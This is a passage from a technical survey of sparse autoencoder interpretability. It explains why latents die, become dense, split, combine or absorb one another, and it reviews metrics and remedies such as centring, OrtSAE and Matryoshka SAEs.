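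For randomly chosen encoder directions, $\gamma$ alone predicts how many latents start with a permanently negative input:

$$P(\text{always negative}) \approx \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is roughly the largest deviation, in standard deviations, expected in the test data (about 4.26 for 100,000 samples). A latent dies if the constant term puts it more than $C$ standard deviations below zero. The formula gives almost no deaths at $\gamma = 1$, about 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$. The share of dead latents cannot exceed half, because half of random directions point towards the mean.

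TopK leaves many more latents dead, since a latent must also rank among the $k$ strongest on at least one token. When the constant term dominates, TopK selects the same few latents every time. The predicted death rate becomes $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$, where $t_k$ depends on the share of latents that can be selected. With 64 selected out of 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the predicted death rate at $\gamma = 15$ is 98%. AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and 98% of its latents were dead at the start.

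Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.89 for latents that never win the TopK competition and 0.82 for latents whose input is always negative. (A value of 1 would mean that $\gamma$ ranks the layers exactly by death rate.) On synthetic data, raising $\gamma$ directly raised the death rate, so the relation is more than a correlation. The formula overestimates deaths in layers where extreme values are common, because an occasional extreme token activates latents that would otherwise never fire.

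Training can in principle repair the damage, because the SAE subtracts its decoder bias before encoding, and the constant term disappears if the bias matches the mean. But the bias learns slowly, and latents that already fire soon learn to reconstruct the mean themselves, which removes most of the error that would have trained the bias. In synthetic experiments with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

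This also explains why the auxiliary loss helps some models much more than others. It uses only dead latents with a positive input, so it sends no gradient to those stuck below zero. Instead, it helps to prevent more deaths later in training, when the winning latents weaken and some fall below zero. At high $\gamma$, most of the dead latents were below zero from the start, so preventing new deaths achieves little.

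The remedy is to start the decoder bias at the centre of the activations. In AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of initially dead latents from 98% to under 5%. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with the auxiliary loss, but almost none with centring. The live latents were also more useful. A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one four times as large matched 73.

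The choice of centre affects how many latents are dead at the start of training. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT-Large, 35% were dead without centring, 88% with the bias set to the ordinary mean, and none with it set to the geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, and a few extreme tokens hardly move it.

Centring does not always prevent dead latents. In Evo1, a genomic model, four directions out of 4,096 carry 99% of the variance. TopK can select only latents aligned with those four, and 58% of latents were still dead after training with a centred bias. Rescaling the activations so that every direction has equal variance eliminated dead latents at the start of training.

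The outlier account convincingly explains differences between models, but it does not explain all the dead latents in very large dictionaries for language models. Simon and colleagues mostly used dictionaries of 8,192 latents, and at that size they could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. Gao and colleagues observed that wider dictionaries have a larger share of dead latents and that latents stop firing at some point during training, which suggests other causes. Barez and colleagues still list dead latents among the failure modes of SAEs.

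### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

A latent that fires on a third of all tokens seems to defeat the purpose of a sparse dictionary. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06%, or at most 78, fired on more than a tenth of tokens. But 70 such latents would together add at least 7 to L0, which is at least 14% of the total in a dictionary with an L0 of 50.

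Evaluations can easily miss dense latents. A common way to score interpretability is to sample latents at random and average their scores, but a random sample of 1,000 would contain less than one dense latent on average. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this average is misleading because it does not penalise dictionaries whose frequently firing latents are hard to interpret.

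Several observations suggested that dense latents were artefacts of training. They tend to be harder to interpret than other latents, and their number depends on the SAE's design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more of them in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs. The form of the penalty may explain the difference, because L1 penalises a latent especially heavily when it fires both often and strongly. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that going back to L1 would remove the dense latents, though the team had not checked.

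In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned them again, but it learned very few. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of ordinary latents, and the new SAE learned dense latents as before. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not make dense latents go away.

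The experiment shows that something in the activations causes dense latents, but not that the language model uses it or that each dense latent represents one feature. Removing those directions would have had the same effect if SAEs tended to assign dense latents to any high-variance direction, meaningful or not.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, in both the encoder and the decoder, which partly explains why they fire so often. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two latents, one for each side. If the quantity is rarely near zero, one of the two is active on nearly every token. Sun and colleagues scored each latent by how close it came to having an exact opposite, which would score 1. Most of the latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

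*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, adds that the two members of a pair never fire on the same token. When the researchers retrained an SAE from a different random start, the dense latents spanned the same subspace, but the individual latents differed, which is a reason to interpret the subspace as a whole and to be cautious about labelling any one latent in it.

### What dense latents represent

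Sun and colleagues used automatic tests to sort the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes.

| Class | What the latents follow | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Early layers for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for the text |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Middle layers |
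| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Most layers |

It makes sense for some of these to be dense. For example, every token has a position in its sentence, and the model needs this information to predict a full stop. But most of the tests behind the table measure correlation or geometry, so they do not show that the model uses the information. Sun and colleagues ran causal tests on two of the classes.

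Sun and colleagues first tested nullspace latents. A language model's final step multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token, and some directions in the activation contribute almost nothing to the result. Nullspace latents read those directions, and at layer 25 they made up 40% of the dense latents. When the researchers removed the direction of one pair of these latents from the activations, the entropy of the model's predictions fell, meaning its predictions became more certain. The effect shrank considerably when they held fixed the normalisation step that rescales each activation before the final matrix.

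A large component in an ignored direction probably lengthens the activation, so normalisation shrinks everything else, including the part that determines the token scores. This makes the predictions less certain. An apparently useless direction can therefore control the model's confidence. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, so their role remains unknown.

The second test concerned context-binding latents, which fire on long stretches of text about one topic. One pair of these latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers had the model continue a text three times, with the activation unchanged, pushed towards one latent in the pair, and pushed towards the other. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages where the first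 latent had fired or to those where the second had.

For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the continuations that changed sides moved in the intended direction. For the 11 strongest pairs, the judge found at most about 5% of cases unclear when the example passages came from the same text, compared with 53–80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions track whichever topic is current and have no fixed meaning across texts.

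The steering result is good evidence that the directions affect what the model writes, but weaker evidence that their meaning changes with the context. A continuation resembles passages from its own text more than passages from unrelated ones, which would make the judge's task easier even if the latent had one abstract meaning throughout. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a meaning. If they are right that the meaning changes, no single written description could fit these latents, and low interpretability scores would reflect the limits of the description more than a fault in the dictionary.

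Together, the six classes explain less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may combine several truly dense features. When features are nearly always present together, an SAE can reconstruct them equally well from any set of directions that spans the same subspace, and training for sparsity does little to make it separate them.

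### Penalising frequent firing

An ordinary L0 penalty depends only on the total number of firings, so one latent that fires on 50% of tokens adds the same penalty as five that fire on 10% each. Adding a term proportional to the square of each latent's firing frequency favors spreading the firing across more latents, because the single latent contributes $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and the five together contribute $5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.05$. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, 2025) modified the sparsity penalty to discourage frequent firing.

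The change may worsen reconstruction. *Jumping Ahead* had already suggested that Gated SAEs might be close to the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error possible without dense latents. If so, a JumpReLU SAE would lose much of its advantage over Gated SAEs if its dense latents were removed.

A reader of the 2025 post raised the more basic objection that if dense latents span a subspace the model uses all the time, a frequency penalty forces the SAE to break that subspace into sparse pieces. These pieces may be easier to describe and may raise the dictionary's interpretability score, even as its latents match the model's own features less well. Sun and colleagues' experiments make this a serious concern for the dense latents they could explain. Nobody knows whether splitting the others would destroy a real feature or separate a mixture. Sun and colleagues propose giving the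 autoencoder separate capacity for dense subspaces, so that its sparse latents don't have to represent them.

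## Why do wider dictionaries split concepts and encode combinations?

Widening a dictionary can also split a broad latent into narrower ones, even with no penalty on frequent firing. Bricken and colleagues observed this and called it feature splitting. Their dictionary with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

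The three latents divide base64 in a sensible way. One fires mostly on letters, another fires mostly on digits, and the third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded its strongest examples and found ordinary text. The letter and digit latents also affect the model's predictions differently. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another, and the digit latent promotes digits much less than the letter latent does.

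### When the general concept disappears

Splitting is harmless, and often informative, as long as a researcher can still find the general concept. The three base64 latents together cover roughly what the single one covered, so a researcher can combine them to detect base64. But this requires knowing that there are three, and a very wide dictionary may split the concept into dozens of latents.

The more worrying case is a general concept that the model uses but that no latent represents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. If the model's later layers respond to punctuation in general, a list of active latents describes the computation at the wrong level. (In feature absorption, a related failure, the general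 latent survives but has gaps.)

Splitting can also mislead researchers who study latents one at a time. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tests whether a single decoder direction strongly affects the model's attention scores. Fewer latents passed in a Llama dictionary of 32,768 latents than in a Gemma dictionary half as wide, and the paper suggests splitting as one reason. If several latents share an important direction, each contributes only part of the attention score and can fall below the test's threshold.

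### Why sparsity favours combinations

Bricken and colleagues found that latents merge as well as split in wider dictionaries, so they don't form a simple tree of broad latents dividing into narrower ones. Their small dictionaries tended to have latents for a token, such as "the", or for a context, such as mathematics. Wider ones had latents for "the" in mathematical text, combining the two. One dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in its own contexts.

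A composite latent is one that represents a combination of separate features. To see why training produces composite latents, suppose every input is either red or blue and either a circle or a square. The network represents these four attributes as orthogonal unit vectors and adds the two that apply, so a red square has the activation $r + s$.

One dictionary has four latents, one for each attribute. Two of them fire on every input, so L0 is 2, and the L1 penalty is also 2. Another dictionary has one latent for each of the four combinations, so only one fires on each input and L0 is 1. Its red-square latent has the decoder direction $(r+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and fires with strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the L1 penalty is about 1.41. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute this with encoder direction $\sqrt{2}(r+s)$ and bias $-\sqrt{2}$, which make the latent's input $\sqrt{2}$ on a red square and zero or less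 on everything else. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly and have the same width, so the sparsity term favours the combinations.

This happens even though colour and shape are independent in the example. The forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* made an early version of the argument, warning that an L1 penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

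Width matters once there are more attributes. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary needs 20 latents to encode the attributes separately and 100 to encode every combination. If it has only 20 latents, it does better to encode the attributes separately, because 20 combination latents could reproduce only 20 of the 100 kinds of input exactly. With 100 latents, it can encode every combination, which halves L0 from two active latents per input to one.

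At intermediate sizes, a mixture does best. A dictionary of 50 latents can keep the 20 attribute latents and use the other 30 for the most common combinations. If those combinations account for 80% of inputs, average L0 falls from 2 to $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$. So as a dictionary grows, we should expect composite latents to appear first for frequent combinations.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that an L1 penalty favors continuing this process until each activation uses only one latent. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on an activation, a single latent pointing along their sum could make the same contribution with a smaller penalty, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined. With unlimited width, one of the optimal dictionaries is therefore the extreme case that Gao and colleagues described,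 in which every activation has a separate latent. Activations that lie on the same ray from the decoder bias can share a latent.

A wide enough dictionary may do well on this objective even without training. Shi and colleagues describe a distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents. Presumably, one of the 1,000 latents usually points close to the activation by chance.

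Dorrell also proves that an optimal L1 dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another latent fires, unless the two point in the same direction. Since every labrador is a dog, "labrador" and "dog" can't both have faithful latents. Training can replace "dog" with a latent for each breed, or keep a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors. Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small, on text like the SAE's training data, and found no violation. The theory assumes an ideal encoder, which real SAEs only approximate, but it implies that a missing "dog" latent is poor evidence that the model lacks a general concept of a dog.

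### Which latents in a wider dictionary are new?

A wider dictionary usually reconstructs better, but that could come from covering new concepts or from cutting up old ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, separated the two by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching:

1. They compare the decoder direction of each latent in the larger dictionary with every direction in the smaller one, and record the highest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles).
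2. Latents below a threshold count as novel. The researchers add them to the smaller dictionary.
3. Latents above it count as reconstruction latents. Adding one usually makes the error worse, because the dictionary then represents the same information twice. The researchers therefore swap them in, removing the similar latents from the smaller dictionary.

The thresholds were 0.7 for eight GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and 0.4 for two Gemma dictionaries. They were chosen by looking at which latents helped, so the boundary between the two groups is approximate.

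Of the latents in a 1,536-latent dictionary, 657 were novel compared with a 768-latent dictionary, and adding latents below the similarity threshold cut the squared error by almost 10%. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity of about 0.3, and the smaller dictionary's error is 3.29 when this latent is active, against 2.70 when it isn't. Between dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, so retraining alone does not explain so many novel latents.

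Swapping in reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0. Some of these latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a composite would. In the colour example, the red-square latent has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with both "red" and "square".

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues looked for composites more directly by training an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. This meta-SAE approximates each direction as a sum of a few meta-latents. For a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, they used a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents and about four meta-latents per direction.

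Many of the results are easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

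The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with their closest counterparts from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Latents in a wide dictionary therefore seem to be built partly from those of a narrow one.

The decomposition is only partial, because the meta-SAE explained just 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remaining variance may reflect what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The overlap it did find could also have another cause. Bricken and colleagues expect features with similar effects on the model's output to have similar directions. If so, the model could have a genuine feature for Einstein near its feature for scientists, and a meta-SAE would find a shared component even though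 the Einstein latent is not a composite. The experiment therefore shows that the directions overlap in an interpretable way, but not that the model assembles Einstein from these parts.

### Pushing decoder directions apart

If composites overlap with their components, penalising overlap should discourage them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add this term to the training loss of a BatchTopK SAE:

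$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\max_{j \neq i}\, \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

The penalty for each latent depends on its most similar neighbour. Comparing all pairs would take too much compute, so each training step randomly divides the latents into groups of 8,192 and compares them only within their group.

They measure composition by training a meta-SAE and recording how much variance it explains, so lower is better. At an L0 of 70 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the penalty reduced this composition rate by 15% and the rate of feature absorption by 65%. The reductions on layer 20 were about 31% and 57%:

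| Dictionary | Explained variance | Mean similarity to nearest neighbour | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

OrtSAE achieves this with little loss in reconstruction. In one case, a BatchTopK latent that fires only on the word "Queen" corresponds to the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the word and one for royal titles. But the composition rate is a weak test of this method, because a meta-SAE compresses directions by using the components they share, and OrtSAE's penalty removes shared components whether or not they came from composites. Random directions would also be hard to compress.

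The drop in absorption is better evidence, because that test concerns when latents fire. The gains on practical tests were modest. OrtSAE did better than BatchTopK at removing spurious correlations from a classifier, but only matched it on sparse probing and autointerpretation scores.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a related remedy that trains a meta-SAE alongside the main dictionary and penalises directions that the meta-SAE can reconstruct. On GPT-2 large, this lowered a measure of overlap between latents by 7.5% and raised autointerpretation scores by 7.6%, but slightly increased downstream loss.

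Both penalties could also separate directions that are close together in the model. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a weaker requirement for hierarchical features. Its encoder picks one latent, subtracts that latent's contribution from the activation, and picks the next to fit what is left. Latents that fire together therefore tend to explain different parts of the activation, but the dictionary can still contain similar directions.

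### Is there one right level of detail?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that dictionary learning with an unlimited dictionary would return something like this, an idealised set of features that smaller dictionaries summarise. On this view, the split latents are closer to the idealised features than the broad ones are. Leask and colleagues conclude instead that no single width gives a canonical set, because narrow dictionaries miss concepts and wide ones contain composites.

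In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer the strongest recent defence of a single set of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ atomic features, and prove that, under certain conditions, dictionaries recover more of these features as they get wider, starting with the most common. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then struggle to describe a tree on its own.

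The colour example differs from these results because every red input in it is equally red, which allows combinations to be both exact and sparser. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, as the theorem requires, the red-square latent can reproduce $r + s$ but not $0.5r + s$, where its closest approximation misses 10% of the squared length. Whether combinations help also depends on the sparsity rule. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ gains nothing from describing a red square with one latent, whereas with $k = 1$ it has to use combinations.

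Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary. The threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7, so a latent for "red square" would just count as a match for "red". Under a stricter test, which matched latents by when and how strongly they fire, 60% still persisted in one model and 66% in the other.

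They also found both general and specific latents in the largest dictionary, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. The best latent for texts with the initial letter "a" became less accurate as width grew, then recovered at the largest widths. However, the researchers had also raised $k$ from 32 to 128 over this range, and the dip disappeared when they gave the narrower dictionaries the larger $k$ as well. This suggests that overly tight sparsity, more than width, caused this split.

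These results are good evidence that many common concepts keep their own latent as dictionaries grow, at least in embedding models. They don't establish that any dictionary is complete, or show how large to make one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines the ideal as one latent per concept, relative to a list of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. Some concepts go missing or share a latent if the dictionary has too few latents for that list, and some latents are duplicates or never fire if it has too many.

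For now, the choice of width has to depend on the purpose. When Leask and colleagues used the single best latent to classify texts in eight datasets, the effect of width varied by dataset. They recommend trying several widths for each task.

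## Why does a general latent fail to fire on specific cases?

In a wide dictionary, a latent for a general concept can fire on most of the right tokens but fail to fire on some, because a narrower latent represents the general concept's direction on those tokens instead. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. It is harder to notice than splitting because every text that activates the general latent fits its label. To find the gaps, a researcher needs a list of the tokens on which the latent should fire.

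### The first-letter task

Spelling provides such a list, since a program can compute a word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues gave a language model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They used only words that form a single token, recorded the model's activation on that token, and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's and compared the two on words held out from training.

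Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B and the open Gemma Scope dictionaries for its residual stream, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The latents classified letters less well than the probes in every dictionary. At low L0, the latents had high precision (most of their firings were correct) but low recall (they missed many words), and the reverse was true at high L0. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

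A latent may have low recall because it needs a strong signal before it fires, but it can also miss specific cases because a more specialized latent fires instead. In a layer-3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a latent for "starts with S", but it doesn't fire on the word "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

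The model uses that contribution. Chanin and colleagues measured how far the correct letter's score exceeded the average score of the other letters. On "short", ablating latent 1085 changed this margin far more than ablating any other latent. When they first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the S direction on "short", and that direction was part of a latent that a researcher would label "short".

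This is a serious problem for anyone using a latent as a detector. A latent for deceptive behaviour could look reliable in every example a researcher inspects and still miss particular kinds of deception.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was greater in dictionaries that were wider or had a lower L0. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern across several designs. Absorption worsened as they increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, although only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

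### Why training rewards the gap

Suppose a parent feature has direction $p$ and a child feature has direction $c$, both of length one and at right angles. The parent occurs alone on 20% of tokens and together with the child on 5%. The child never occurs without the parent, just as the word "short" always starts with S.

With one faithful latent per feature, one latent fires on 20% of tokens and two fire on 5%, so L0 is $0.20 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.30$. Alternatively, the child's latent can write both directions while the parent's latent stays silent whenever the child is present. Reconstruction is still perfect, but only one latent ever fires at a time, and L0 falls to 0.25. These weights produce that result:

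| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | $p - c$ | $p$ |
| Child's | $c$ | $p + c$ |

When a token has only the parent feature, the activation is $p$. The parent's latent computes $(p - c)\cdot p = 1$, the child's computes 0, and the decoder returns $p$. When a token has both features, the activation is $p + c$. The parent's latent then computes $(p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 0$, the child's computes 1, and the decoder returns $p + c$.

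Training can reach full absorption gradually. Chanin and colleagues replace the parent's encoder direction with $p - \delta c$ and the child's decoder direction with $c + \delta p$, where $\delta$ ranges from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$. When both features are present, the strengths of the two latents sum to $2 - \delta$, so the average L1 penalty falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25 as $\delta$ increases.

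Their proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one, but most SAEs fix its length at one. The child's latent then has to fire more strongly, and the sum becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This sum also falls as $\delta$ increases, but the average penalty ends at 0.27. A penalty on the number of active latents does not fall until $\delta$ reaches 1 and the parent's latent stops firing. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have neither penalty, but absorption frees a latent to reconstruct something else.

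Trained SAEs behaved as predicted. In the earlier toy experiment with four features, the SAE learned the absorbing solution once one of the rare features occurred only with the common one, but it still recovered the other two features correctly. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features also showed absorption.

Absorption can be partial. If the parent's strength varies from token to token, the child's latent cannot supply the right amount of both directions, so the parent's latent fires weakly to make up the difference. In one toy run, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without the parent. With the parent absent from 5% of the child's occurrences, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1 when the parent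 was alone.

In the table above, each latent's encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.71. Chanin and colleagues suggest that such mismatches might help detect absorption, and perhaps even recover the hierarchy. But a mismatch can have other causes. In the earlier two-feature example, the French latent needed different encoder and decoder directions to cancel interference from legal text.

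### Measuring absorption by ablation and by projection

Chanin and colleagues' original metric counts only clear cases:

1. They use k-sparse probing to find the main latents for a letter. If adding another latent raises the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they treat it as part of an ordinary split, such as one between capital and lower-case L.
2. They collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
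3. On each of these words, they estimate the effect of ablating every latent on the model's answer.
4. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It is probably an underestimate, because it misses words where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the spelling information to the position where the model outputs its answer, so ablating latents on the original word has little effect.

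Karvonen and colleagues replaced ablation with projection so that they could test any layer. For each latent, they multiply its strength by the dot product of its decoder direction with the probe direction $w$, which gives the amount of the letter's direction that the latent writes. If the main latents together write less of it than the activation contains, the score for that word is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{other}} f_i\, d_i \cdot w, \qquad M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\, d_i \cdot w$$

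Only latents with a positive contribution count towards $A$. The score is zero if the main latents account for the whole direction, and the final result is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that this kind of absorption fraction can detect when the parent's latent still fires, but more weakly.

The published settings require no minimum similarity to the probe and no minimum contribution, and they allow any number of absorbing latents. Suppose the main latent contributes 0.9 to a letter direction whose full strength is 1, and 30 unrelated latents each contribute 0.01 because their directions overlap slightly with the probe's. The score is $0.3/1.2$, or 25%, even though no latent has absorbed the concept. Scores from the two metrics therefore shouldn't be compared.

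Limited evidence suggests that the metrics also disagree outside spelling. Jakub Dvořák's 2026 blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* tested whether dictionaries absorb the property of being capitalised. A projection metric that looked for one dominant latent found absorption on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation metric found no absorption on 727 tokens in Gemma-2-2B or 273 in Gemma-2-9B, although the larger model did the task with 91% accuracy.

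This result is weak evidence because it comes from one author, is based on one property and one family of dictionaries, and the 12% is only slightly above the random baseline. A zero on the ablation metric also doesn't rule out absorption by several latents together. Dvořák suggests that the dictionary may spread capitalisation over several latents, in which case neither metric would describe it well.

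### When does a family collapse into one direction?

Chanin and colleagues use "absorption" for cases where a specific latent fires and the general one does not. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for nearly the opposite, where a general direction replaces the specific ones. Its theory addresses when a dictionary should represent apples, bananas and pears by a single fruit direction.

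In their model, each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared parent direction, $r_i$ is specific to the child, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the specific part. The vectors $v$ and all the $r_i$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. If $k$ children are present, the activation is $kv + \alpha\sum r_i$. Each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$.

A dictionary of children reconstructs the activation perfectly with $k$ latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent uses one latent and misses all the specific parts, at a cost of $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent is cheaper when

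$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. There is no boundary with one child present, because the loss is $\lambda$ with the child's latent and $\lambda + \alpha^2$ with the parent's. The formula therefore can't explain the first-letter results, where each token is only one word.

In all 30 synthetic-data settings, the formula's prediction was within 15% of the point at which using the parent gave a lower loss on half the samples. This is a weak test because the researchers derived the formula from the same two strategies whose losses they compared. Trained TopK SAEs are more informative, and they switched within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the specific parts.

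The evidence from real models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues studied public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M using families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Their preregistered test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's estimated boundary and how consistently one latent dominated its members. The correlation was +0.41 on Pythia-160M, and the test also failed on Pythia-410M. They traced much of the problem to family size, which affected both quantities.

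They then developed another measure, which compares how well decoder directions match the parent with how well they match the children. Across 50 families, its correlation with the estimated boundary was −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11, after controlling for family size. They finalized the method before testing it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these correlations.

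The replication on new families is good evidence that the dictionaries reflect something about noun families, but much weaker evidence for the boundary itself, because the researchers had chosen a different way of computing the parent direction for each layer, and TopK dictionaries have no $\lambda$ to compare with the formula. Adding a parent direction to the model's activations raised the parent category's score by the same amount as adding a child direction, so the experiment could not isolate a parent feature.

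### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption in the original sense by changing the reconstruction loss. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and require several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the activation on their own:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

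$\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The main dictionary has 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536. The early latents contribute to every reconstruction, so training tends to make them represent common, general concepts.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the parent's latent is in the smallest prefix and the child's latent appears only in the full dictionary. If the parent's latent fires on a token with activation $p + c$, the small dictionary returns $p$, with a squared error of 1. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent, the small dictionary returns zero, with an error of 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the activation exactly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the reconstruction loss and saves one active latent. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, absorption lowers the total loss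 only if $\lambda$ is above 1, and with a penalty that large, a separate latent for the child would not lower the loss either.

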